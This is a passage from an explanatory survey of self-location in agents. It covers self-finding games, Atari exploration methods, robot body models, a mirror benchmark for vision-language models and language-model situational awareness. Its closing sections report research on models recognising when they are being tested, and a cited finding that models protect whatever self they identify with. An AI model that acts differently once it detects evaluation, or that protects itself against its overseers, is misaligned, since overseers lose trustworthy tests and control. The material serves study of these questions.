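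Each theory of small agents suggests a version of this measure. For a logical inductor, it would be how wrong its beliefs about its own beliefs are on a given day. For Kosoy's agent, it would be the loss it incurs while several worlds could still be running its code. Orseau and Ring would count only the effect on the agent's score, while Lewandowski and colleagues measure how much a self-model improves by continuing to learn. None of these theories yet predicts how accurate a self-model an agent of a given size can maintain in a world that changes at a given rate.

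## How quickly do people and game-playing programs find themselves?

A player who joins a crowded video game can find their own character by moving the controller and watching which one moves. In *The computational self*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls the task of finding it "the avatar problem" and proposes that people locate themselves in the real world in much the same way. The warehouse robot with twenty moving dots on its plan faces the same problem.

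De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, including Paul, studied the problem experimentally in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). They built simple video games in which the player sees several candidates and has to work out which one is their own in order to play well. They gave the games to 124 people and to well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, using a neural network to pick actions that lead to higher scores.

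The people were nearly optimal at finding themselves, but the programs were far from optimal, even though the same algorithms are excellent at learning much more complex games.

### What near-optimal play means

De Freitas and colleagues start from a minimal idea of a self, in which an agent represents a body at a particular place and time and tags that body as the one taking the actions. They call attaching this tag self-orienting, and point out that an agent has to keep doing it. In terms of the three parts of self-location, their games test whether a player can find the body it controls, but not whether the player knows what computes its decisions.

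An optimal player identifies its own dot as fast as the evidence on the screen allows. With eight dots, one of which always moves as the player directs, that takes about 2.4 moves on average, so someone who needed three would be nearly optimal. Thirty moves would be slow for this task but reasonable if the dot moved as directed only 55% of the time, so a move count is misleading unless it is compared with the optimal player's count on the same task.

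Near-optimal play doesn't imply that people do Bayesian calculations in their heads, because crossing off the dots that move the wrong way works about as well. If the dot they control sometimes moves the wrong way too, keeping a rough count of each dot's matches also works about as well.

### How a good player can fail to find itself

Most video games never require players to search for the character they control. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road full of cars. Because the chicken is the same every time, a program can learn from the score to press "up" when there is a gap above it, without working out that it controls the chicken and not the cars.

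A habit of this kind is useless if a different candidate responds to the controls in each round. The program then has to learn a procedure of pressing a button, watching what moves, remembering the result and trying again. Its score improves only once it can do most of this, so trial and error gives it little guidance until then.

Many programs also have too little memory to find themselves reliably. A common design for Atari games takes only the last four screens as input, which show three moves, and includes no record of which buttons the program pressed. Suppose the input also included the three commands, and one of eight dots obeyed 55% of the time while the others moved at random. Even the best way of comparing the moves with the commands would pick the right dot only about 41% of the time. Playing for longer wouldn't help, because old evidence drops out of the input as new evidence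 arrives.

The program can get round this by using the screen as a memory. If all eight dots start in the same column and the program holds down "left" for forty moves, its own dot will end up about sixteen squares to the left on average, while a random dot will typically be within about five squares of where it began. The program can then identify its dot from a single screen. But it loses this record once it starts steering the dot somewhere useful, unless it has another way to store which dot is its own.

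These difficulties affect how long a program takes to learn to search, which is different from its identification time. A program might need ten million moves of practice to learn to press a button and look for a match, and then find itself within three moves in every later round. The people in the experiment had completed the equivalent of this training before the experiment began.

### Is the comparison fair?

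The main objection to comparing people with these programs is that people start with relevant experience. An adult has spent decades moving a body and watching what happens, and has probably used a cursor or a game controller thousands of times. A program that starts with random settings has no information that the screen shows objects, that objects persist from one moment to the next, or that it might control one of them.

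This kind of knowledge matters a great deal in video games. When researchers hid the visual cues that players normally rely on in one game, the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. The self-finding games don't show that human brains learn faster from scratch, because none of the human players started from scratch.

The human result still stands despite this objection, because the benchmark is separate from the programs. But the result depends on what the optimal player knows at the start, since the player is optimal only relative to that knowledge. In the example with the dots, this includes the list of candidates and how each one behaves. People who come close to such a benchmark must either start with a similar list or put one together very quickly.

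According to Paul, a person facing a new problem has to identify the environments they could be in, locate themselves in the relevant one, and then frame the problem from that position. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* models this process with an agent that first chooses how to represent its situation, including which agent it is, and then plans from that point of view. On two sets of games, this model captured features of people's problem-solving that rival models missed, particularly the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem. So people may spend most of their time working out the candidates, since they need only a few moves to find themselves once they have the list.

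A fairer test would give the programs some of the same preparation people have. Researchers could train a program with a long memory on thousands of self-finding games with different graphics and rules, then count how many moves it needs to find itself in a new one. If it matched people, their advantage would come from experience. If it still did badly, the more likely cause would be how the program learns or represents objects. De Freitas and colleagues regard self-orienting as a target for engineers who want flexible agents, and this training is one way to pursue it.

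### Telling the program to look for what it controls

Another approach is to build the search into the program. In the 1960s, psychologists studying infants used the term "contingency awareness" for noticing which events depend on one's own behaviour. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling brought the idea into reinforcement learning in their 2012 paper, *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*. They defined it as recognising that the agent controls some of what it will observe next, while the environment alone determines the rest.

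Their program learned to predict how the screen would change and used these predictions to track the regions the player controlled. It then combined the location of these regions with a simpler description of the screen. As *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, this description divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which colours appear in each.

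The combination matters because the meaning of a yellow patch in a given tile in Freeway depends on where the chicken is. If the chicken is in the next tile, the patch may be a car about to hit it, but if the chicken is on the far side of the road, the patch is harmless. A program that evaluates each tile separately can't represent this difference, so it needs a separate entry for "yellow here while I am there".

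Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on 46 games they had not used to develop it. Contingency features were among the standard ways of describing an Atari screen for some time afterwards, until programs that learned their own features from raw pixels replaced them. The 2012 method also needed a simulator of the game to label what the player controlled.

### Finding the avatar by guessing the button

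*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for labels. Its program compares two consecutive screens and predicts which button it pressed between them. It can check every prediction because it has a record of its button presses. The cars in Freeway move in the same way whatever the program does, so it has to use the chicken to predict well.

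The program divides the screen into a 9 by 9 grid. For each cell (i, j) it computes a list of scores e(i, j), one for each possible button, based on what is in the cell and how it has changed. It also gives each cell a share of its attention, α(i, j), and the 81 shares add up to one. The guess is

probability of each button = softmax[ Σ α(i, j) e(i, j) ],

where softmax is a standard function that turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce the log loss on the button that the program really pressed. Attention therefore moves to the cells that reveal the button, and the program takes the cell with the most attention as its own location.

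The conditions that slowed the agent with the dots cause trouble here too. A program that mostly presses one button learns little from its guesses. Buttons do nothing while the character is mid-jump, so some pairs of screens contain no evidence of which button was pressed. Choi and colleagues add a term to the training that spreads attention more evenly when the button is impossible to guess. They also train each cell to guess separately, so that the program can recover if it has been attending to the wrong place.

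The researchers compared the program's estimates of its position with the true position in the console's memory. In four games, the estimates were typically off by one or two cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground temple, the error rose when the program first reached the second room, about 10 million steps into training, then fell quickly as it learned what the new room looked like. At four screens per step and 60 screens per second, 10 million steps is more than a week of continuous play.

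### What the scores show

The program uses its location to explore. Each time it arrives in a situation, it earns a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has been there. The first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 0.1. A situation consists of the program's position on the screen, the room it seems to be in and the points it has collected so far. Points are included because the program needs to behave differently in a room once it has picked up the key.

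Choi and colleagues added this bonus to a standard learning algorithm called A2C. They also ran a version that read its true location from the console's memory, to see how much the errors in self-location cost. These are the best average scores within 100 million steps, for five of the eight games they tried:

| Game | A2C alone | With learned location | With true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7 | 34 | 34 |
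| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Venture | 0 | 204 | 1,100 |

In Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned location worked as well as the true one. Private Eye has many rooms that look alike, and the program often confused them, so it probably lost points because it didn't know which room it was in. In Venture it recognised the rooms about as well as possible, so its shortfall more likely came from misjudging where its character was within them.

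A bonus for new situations is not enough by itself. When Choi and colleagues gave A2C a bonus based on a compressed code for the whole screen, it scored only 412 on Montezuma's Revenge. An enemy's movement can change that code and so count as a new situation, while the character's location changes only when the character moves. With PPO, a different base algorithm, and 500 million steps, the method based on location scored 11,618, compared with 29 for PPO alone.

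That is strong evidence that knowing its own location can help a program explore, but this knowledge isn't necessary. Random network distillation, another method from the same period, rewards a program for reaching screens whose features it predicts badly. It never singles out the player's character, yet Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it performed about as well on Montezuma's Revenge.

High scores from the attention method don't imply that it would do well in games like those of De Freitas and colleagues, because it computes each cell's share of attention from how that cell looks in a single screen. The program learns what its character looks like during training and then recognises it by sight. Eight identical dots would all get about the same attention, however differently they responded to the buttons. To find its own dot, the program would also have to compare each dot's recent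 moves with its own commands.

### A descendant in 2026

The guessing method is still in use. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents a program called Wayfarer, which learns short routines such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. It looks for features of the game that change slowly, and rewards each routine for raising or lowering one of them. Slow features are useful because they tend to differ between distant parts of the game, which a program that presses buttons at random rarely reaches.

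A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the program can't affect it, so a routine could collect rewards just for watching the timer. Wayfarer therefore trains its features partly by comparing two screens and guessing which button it pressed, as Choi and colleagues' program did, but Wayfarer's screens can be several steps apart. Features that help with the guess tend to describe things the program controls. Lintunen and Machado report that Wayfarer performed worse overall when they left out the guessing.

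After 200 million screens, or about 39 days of continuous play, Wayfarer's median score on Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, compared with a human reference score of 4,753. DreamerV3, a leading program that plans with a learned model of the game, scored 2,524, and two older standard programs scored zero. The median slightly overstates Wayfarer's performance, since its five runs averaged 4,187, which is below the human score.

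Choi and colleagues' A2C version had reached 4,100 with the same number of screens, so scores on this game improved little in eight years. Gains were larger on other games, such as Private Eye, where Wayfarer's median was 40,468, compared with 5,316 for the older program. The comparison is rough, because the older figures are peak scores from a program that played sixteen copies of the game at once. Wayfarer played one copy of a harder version, in which the console sometimes ignores a command and repeats the previous one.

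One of Wayfarer's tests comes close to showing what happens when the surroundings change. Lintunen and Machado took a copy of the program from very early in training, when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and put it in rooms it had never visited. One routine for going right and down ladders and another for going left along ropes still worked, and both avoided deadly skulls. The program had learned something about controlling its character that didn't depend on the room. But the character looked the same in every room, so the test doesn't show whether Wayfarer could cope if control passed to a different figure. Like the older programs, Wayfarer remembers only the last few screens, and Lintunen and Machado say they would like to add a longer memory.

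These scores measure how many points a program earns after weeks or months of play, not how quickly it identifies itself, and a program can earn many points without ever having to choose between lookalikes. There seems to be no published test of agents from 2025 or 2026 on De Freitas and colleagues' games, though one may exist. The programs' poor results in 2023 may therefore not apply to current agents, many of which have long memories and have learned from huge amounts of human writing. The nearest recent equivalent is *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), in which an agent shares a mirrored room with up to six others and has to find the reflection that follows its own movements.

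## Can robots and vision-language agents recognise their own bodies?

The players in the video-game experiments knew what their buttons were for and only had to find the figure they controlled. A robot can start with less information. Its program may receive one list of numbers from the sensors and send another to the motors, with no information about what either list means.

### Sensors and motors without labels

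Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, had a learning program control a simulated robot. The robot moved around a 6 by 4 metre room on two treads, like a tank. Of its 29 sensors, 24 measured the distance to the nearest object in different directions, one measured the battery's voltage and four made up a compass. One distance sensor was broken and always gave the same reading. The program had no information about the robot except that it received 29 numbers and sent two.

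For five minutes, the program picked a random command, held it for a second and then picked another. At ten readings a second, this gave it 3,000 observations from 300 commands. It then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. The first was the average difference between their readings at the same moment,

d(i, j) = average over t of |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|,

where xᵢ(t) is the reading of sensor i at time t. The second was the difference in how often each sensor gave low, middling or high readings overall.

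Neighbouring distance sensors point in nearly the same direction, so their readings stay close together. The program treated two sensors as similar if they passed both comparisons, then joined chains of similar sensors into groups. This put all 23 working distance sensors in one group and left each of the other six sensors on its own. The program then looked for an arrangement of points whose distances matched the differences between the grouped sensors. Two dimensions were enough, and the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was. Distances alone can't show whether the ring runs clockwise or anticlockwise, because its mirror image has the same distances.

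To learn about its motors, the program tried each of 32 command combinations many times in different places and averaged how the readings shifted around the ring for each combination. A standard statistical method reduced these effects to two basic motions, turning and advancing.

The program learned much of a bridge hypothesis from scratch, but under easy conditions. It was connected to only one robot, its sensors had no noise, and nothing in the room moved unless the robot did.

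Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, trained a network to predict a movable sensor's reading after each movement. They argue that an agent can learn which motor settings put the sensor in nearby places if its surroundings stay still during each movement. To learn how far apart those places are, the agent also needs the surroundings to shift between movements, so that it gets the same view from different positions.

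Their agent had a fixed base. A robot that drives around can see many different views with the same joint angles, so Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, describe moves instead of postures. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's predictions about how its moves change its sensations combine in the same way as the moves. For example, if the agent predicts that one move will always cancel the effect of another, it has learned that the first move undoes the second. The proof assumes that the agent can undo every move, which is false for a robot that jumps off a ledge it can't climb. Such conditions determine whether an agent can learn about its apparatus, but not how many movements it needs to do so.

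### Sixteen chosen movements

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University gave a four-legged robot the task of working out its own shape. Like an agent that follows Chernoff's rule, it chose movements that would separate its hypotheses. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It followed this procedure:

1. Make a random movement and record how the body tilts.
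2. Search for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in much the same way.
3. Find the movement for which these 15 bodies give the most different predictions.
4. Make that movement, add the result to the record and return to step 2.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to plan a way of walking. Unlike Chernoff's agent, which starts with a complete list of hypotheses, the robot had to invent its candidate models as it went.

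When the robot chose its own movements, it found a model of its body with the parts connected correctly in 13 of 30 runs. Two other versions of the method, which used 16 random movements, did so in 7 and 8 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer after the robot lost part of a leg. Its estimate of the leg's new length was off by an average of 2.2 cm with chosen movements, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm with random ones. By then the robot already knew how its parts were connected and had to learn only their sizes.

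Each run took only sixteen movements but also about 250,000 simulations, which identification time does not include. The robot had no direct way to check its answer. Its candidates tended to agree more when they were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.43.

### One wave at a mirror

The program in the simulated room and the robot at Cornell each had only one body to consider. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, built a robot that had to pick itself out from other moving things. Nico was a humanoid torso with the proportions of a one-year-old child. It swept its arm to a random position about every five seconds while its camera tracked whatever moved. For each object in view, Nico compared three hypotheses:

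- The object is inanimate, and any apparent movement is random.
- The object is Nico. It usually moves when Nico's motors run and stays still when they don't.
- The object is someone else. It moves in the way Nico does, but Nico can't sense its motors and has to infer when they are running.

The second hypothesis depends on the chance of seeing movement when the motors are running and the chance when they are not. Nico started with 50% for both and, after watching its own arm for four minutes, or about 48 sweeps, settled on roughly 73% and 11%. Over the same period, it learned that inanimate objects appear to move about 2% of the time.

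These numbers partly explain how quickly Nico could recognise itself. Under its prior, a new object was eight times as likely to be inanimate as to be Nico. Each video frame in which the object moved while the motors were running multiplied the odds of "Nico" over "inanimate" by 0.73/0.02, or about 36. The odds were 4.6 to 1 in favour of "Nico" after one such frame and 167 to 1 after two.

Ruling out another person is harder, because people also move and tend to keep moving once they start. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes when the arm starts or stops. If a person starts moving about as rarely as Nico does, the first moving frame of a sweep favours "Nico" over "someone else" by a factor of about six, and later frames add less.

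Gold and Scassellati repeated the whole experiment 20 times. Each time, Nico classified its mirror image as itself after a single complete sweep. It also classified Gold as someone else every time, although his behaviour ranged from sitting and checking his watch to juggling.

This is a measured identification time for a physical robot, but the task was narrow. Nico used only whether an object was moving, so a person who moved exactly when Nico did would have counted as Nico. It also put its arm and the arm's reflection in the same category without recognising that one was an image of the other.

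Animals take much longer. In 1970, Gordon Gallup gave a chimpanzee ten days with a mirror, then put red dye on its face while it was unconscious. When it woke, it used the mirror to reach for the marks. Adult chimpanzees typically take a few days to stop treating the reflection as another animal, and children recognise themselves only at about two years old. Gold and Scassellati suggest that animals have more complicated models of their own movement, which take longer to learn. Such a model may also predict where the body should appear, and a mirror shows it somewhere else. They conclude that the mirror test may measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback, and that an animal could pass it without understanding other minds.

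### Learning a body from video

Newer robots learn much more about their bodies than the two numbers Nico used. Columbia Engineering describes robots that learn the structure of their bodies by watching their own movements on camera, and use this knowledge to cope with damage. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a system that learns to control a robot from video of the robot's random movements, but it needs several cameras for training and must be retrained from scratch for each new robot.

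Such methods can depend on an unusually clear view. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) adds visual noise and clutter to test one that used clean silhouettes of a robot against a white background. With an empty background, the robot also doesn't have to work out which body is its own, because only one is visible. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), two earlier visual methods assumed that the robot's own body had already been identified in the picture.

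*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) does not make this assumption for a humanoid robot that shares a scene with other bodies. The robot needs some idea of its body to recognise it, but it can't learn what its body is like until it has identified which one to watch. It solves this problem by matching its joint sensor readings with what it sees. Once it has found the matching body, it learns a three-dimensional model that predicts which space its body will fill in a given posture. It can then use the model to reach for targets, plan movements that avoid collisions and copy a person's movements.

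Joint angles can give a robot far more information for identifying its own body than Nico got from its record of whether its motors were running. A person could fool Nico by waving at the right moments, but to fool this robot they would probably have to copy its postures as well.

### A mirror test for vision-language models

These robots all run software that engineers designed for learning about a body. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) instead tested general-purpose vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot and saw the room through the robot's eyes, but couldn't see the robot's body directly. It had to find the robot's reflection, use it to work out the body's colour, and walk to whichever of three cubes was the same colour.

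At each step, the model received the current picture, its position and a brief text record of what it had done. It could move forward or back, turn by 30 degrees, or finish by choosing a cube. It had at most 100 steps, and a random choice of cube would be right a third of the time. There were five conditions:

- **Mirror.** The room contains a mirror, which has no label or frame.
- **No mirror.** The task is the same, but nothing is meant to reveal the robot's colour.
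- **False colour.** The mirror is back, but the instructions begin by telling the model that it is a robot of some other colour.
- **Other robots.** Between one and six other robots move around the room, and some may have the same colour as the model's robot.
- **Clutter.** Other robots and loose cubes partly hide the reflection. The model doesn't choose a cube, but gives its own colour when it decides to finish. With ten possible colours, a random guess would be right about a tenth of the time.

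Ziliotto and colleagues ran eight models for 21 episodes in each condition, 840 episodes in all. Converted from the published rates, these are the numbers of correct final answers out of 21:

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
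| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

In the basic condition with a mirror, the success rate ranged from 0.905 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.095 for Ministral 3 14B. Every model did worse without the mirror, although Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only one fewer correct answer. Several models scored well below the seven correct answers expected from guessing, because they often ran out of steps without choosing a cube.

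The instructions differed between conditions, which affects what these scores mean. In the four conditions with cubes to choose from, the models were told to identify their colour using mirror evidence, so they didn't have to realise for themselves that a mirror might help. In the cluttered room, they were asked only to explore and observe the other robots, although each reply had to include an identification. Some of the low scores there may come from models that weren't trying to find out their colour.

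### Seeing, naming and choosing

A model can recognise its reflection and still fail the task. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every basic episode, but its success rate was only 0.571. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such results to a failure to extract and use the information in the reflection. Their other measures suggest that the model had more trouble using it than extracting it. The model named its true colour at some point in 19 of the 21 episodes with a mirror, compared with 2 of the 21 without one. It still chose the wrong cube in three of the mirror episodes and did not finish another six.

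Ministral scored low for a similar reason. It named its true colour in 14 of the basic episodes but finished only three, two of them correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best without the false statement about its colour but had the largest drop with it, from 19 correct choices to 3. It had the mirror in view at some point in every episode, yet named its true colour in only six. GPT 5.1 made 11 correct choices with or without the false statement.

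The statement appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally describe a model's role, so a model has some reason to believe it. But an ideal reasoner could correct the mistake quickly. If the robot must be one of three colours, and the agent considers the statement 99% reliable and each look in the mirror 90% reliable, then after one look that contradicts the statement, the stated colour is still 11 times as likely as the one in the mirror. After a second independent look that shows the same colour, the colour in the mirror is more likely than the stated one. Claude had the mirror in view for an average of about 37 steps per episode. Those views were not independent, but they gave it many chances to notice the conflict.

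With other robots in the room, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 15 times, and Claude and Qwen 14 times each. The remaining models scored between 4 and 8, close to chance. Gemini improved on its score of 9 in the basic condition, possibly because it kept the mirror in view for an average of 23 steps instead of 7.

A correct choice in this condition doesn't prove that the model found the right reflection, because it could have picked another robot of the same colour. Comparing movements would show which reflection was the right one, but each model saw only one still picture at a time and had to rely on text for what had come before. In the basic condition, a model doesn't need to compare movements, since it can assume that the only robot in the mirror is its own.

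### Naming a colour before seeing it

Ziliotto and colleagues also counted the episodes in which a model named a colour for itself before or without seeing the mirror. They call this confabulation. Without a mirror, Claude confabulated in all 21 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19, GPT 5.1 in 8 and Ministral in 5.

Claude then chose the right cube in 11 of those 21 episodes, although the room contained no reflection. A model that guessed every time would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time, so it would not be surprising if one of eight models did so by luck. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition unless the same model does much worse without a reflection. Qwen clearly passes this test, choosing correctly 15 times with the mirror and 3 times without it. Claude's improvement from 11 correct choices without the mirror to 19 with it is also unlikely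 to be pure luck.

First-person language is even weaker evidence, because a model can write "my body is red" without having seen its body. With the mirror present, Claude named a colour too early in 13 of 21 episodes and Qwen in 12. The two models that chose the right cube most often also named a colour without evidence most often.

The published rates imply that Claude made at least 12 of its 13 early claims before a mirror appeared, but only three of them were scored as wrong. If each claim had a one in three chance of being right, nine or more out of 12 would be right only about 0.4% of the time. The scoring may have missed early glimpses of the reflection or counted blank answers as claims, or something else in the scene may have revealed the colour.

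### Time to decision

The benchmark's time to decision is the number of steps a model takes before it finishes, or 100 if it never does. With the mirror, the averages were:

| Model | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37 |
| Gemma4 31B | 48 |
| GPT 5.1 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 |
| Gemma4 26B | 93 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 94 |

An agent that decides quickly may be guessing. Without a mirror, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished after 15 steps on average, while GPT 5.1 took 98. Taking many steps can mean that an agent searched carefully or, as with Ministral, that it failed to stop. The step count also includes the walk to the cube.

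Identification time would instead end when the model's answer about its colour became correct and stayed correct. An efficient agent should be able to reach that point early in an episode, because the robot's camera view is wide enough to cover the whole room in eight turns if nothing blocked it.

The samples are too small to rank most of the models. With 12 correct choices out of 21, for example, a model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 37% to 75%. Every episode also used the same simulator, and the instructions were nearly the same across the four cube tasks. Models released since the benchmark appeared in May 2026 may do better. Ziliotto and colleagues suggest extending the test to video, which would let a model compare each reflection's movements with its own commands, as Nico did.

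## What do language-model agents know about their own situation, and how soon?

The vision-language models at the mirror had to find a simulated body. Most language-model agents have no body, but each has a situation, which includes the company that trained it, the machine and tools it is running with, and whether the user is doing real work or testing it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, together with its use of that knowledge when it acts.

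### What counts as the self?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, determine how it responds to any input. A company may load the same weights onto thousands of machines and use them for millions of conversations, so it isn't obvious what "I" refers to in any one of them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares four answers:

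- **The model** is the abstract function that the weights and the network's design define.
- **The physical instance** is a piece of hardware that runs the model for some period.
- **The virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **The thread** is the conversation itself, even if several models write parts of it.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the first answer, partly because a model, unlike an instance, doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because the same model behaves very differently in different contexts. A piece of hardware may behave no more consistently. The last two answers differ when a system hands a conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model. *Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance even then, which implies that such a conversation involves two minds.

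An agent also has a scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines identity by the state of the scaffold. An agent is identifiable if this state is close enough to a reference state, and its continuity is high if the state changes little from one step to the next. Suppose an agent can differ from its original state by up to 30% and still be identifiable, and it rewrites 2% of its scaffold at every step, never the same part twice. Its continuity stays at 98%, but from the sixteenth step it is no longer identifiable as the original agent. A third measure, consistency, is how similar the agent's answers are when it is asked the same question about its identity in repeated runs, so an agent that gave the same false answer every time would score perfectly.

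A model might also identify with the assistant character. Training teaches the network to write as an assistant with a certain name and manner, but an operator can replace that character with new instructions without changing the weights. What a model identifies with can affect its behavior. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares model variants that identify with their parameters, their objective, their preferences or the current instance, and finds that they protect whichever one they identify with.

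The evidence for identifying each of these candidates arrives at different times. Facts about the weights are the same in every conversation, so training can supply them. Today's date, or whether the files in a folder belong to a real customer, can't be in the weights if training ended earlier, so the instance has to learn such facts from its input. Learning speed is therefore counted in training examples for facts about the weights, and in messages or actions within a session for facts about the instance's situation.

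### From training text to behaviour

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines situational awareness by three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how people develop, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and have self-locating knowledge of these facts. A model that failed the last condition would know the facts but not apply them to itself, like Lingens reading his own biography without realising it is about him.

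Training text includes research papers and code about language models, so it can teach a model a lot about how such models work. But the first stage of training only rewards predicting what people wrote, which does little to make the model apply those facts to itself. Later training can directly reward the model for describing itself accurately.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a language model can act on a fact from its training text without any examples of the behaviour. They invented seven chatbots with one task each, such as Pangolin, which answers every question in German. They trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots, then asked it questions as if it were one of them. The prompt gave the chatbot's name but not its task.

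After training on 300 copies of the same description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases of each description raised the score to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best model scored 9%.

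Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked, so knowing a fact and acting on it developed at different speeds. The number of training examples also predicts neither speed well, since 300 paraphrases had far more effect than 300 copies. The order of information in a sentence matters too. A model that had learned from one sentence that a certain man was mayor of a town did not become more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. For similar reasons, a model might learn that Pangolin answers in German, notice that it is answering in German, and still not conclude that it is Pangolin.

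In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues measured how much one such fact can speed up learning. They gave models up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. A model that had never read that Pangolin answers in German never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. A model that had read this was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training updates, and its reward reached about 9.2.

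These experiments tested only one component of situational awareness, because the prompt still told the model which chatbot to be. Later researchers asked models about themselves more directly. Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes as more than 13,000 questions and instructions in seven categories.

### Recognising a test

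One of those categories covers evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in twelve models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The model's score for that transcript was the share of its answers that indicated a test.

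The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Some of that performance may come from clues that have little to do with a conversation's purpose. Every model rated real conversations with Claude models as more like ordinary use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. The questions also prompted the models to think about testing, so the scores don't show how often a model would think of it unprompted.

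*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines when evaluation awareness appears in training, using two sizes of Olmo3, a model whose developers publish copies from several stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The next copy was also trained on example answers, the third on people's or models' preferences between answers, and the last on reasoning.

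The researchers first compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two and checked whether it also separated real chats from questions in an honesty test. It did so to some extent in the base models and clearly better after training on example answers, with little change afterwards.

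They also had another model judge whether the answers to 1,000 honesty-test questions showed any sign of evaluation awareness, including weak or ambiguous signs:

| Training stage | Olmo3 7B | Olmo3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

With only four copies of each model, we can say which stage changed the network's activations most but not how many examples it took. Honesty-test questions also differ from chats in style, so a network could separate the two without representing that anyone is testing it. Heidari and colleagues found almost no link between how test-like a prompt looked in the activations and whether the answer mentioned a test. However, shifting the activations in the test-like direction made several models mention tests more often.

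Anthropic recorded a much larger change in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues report from its system card that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite research which found that training on capabilities alone led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how it was being assessed. Models may mention tests more often because they recognise more of them, or because they have become more inclined to comment on the ones they recognise.

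How soon a model can tell within a session that it is being tested depends on how common tests are as well as on the clues. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, rates consistent with an AUROC near the top of the range. Only about 4% of the conversations it flags would be tests. Now suppose it meets independent clues that are each ten times as common in tests as in real use. Starting from 1%, three such clues would raise its probability of a test to 91%, and four would raise it to 99%. Nobody knows these frequencies for real traffic, so the example shows only how quickly a few strong clues can outweigh a low starting probability.

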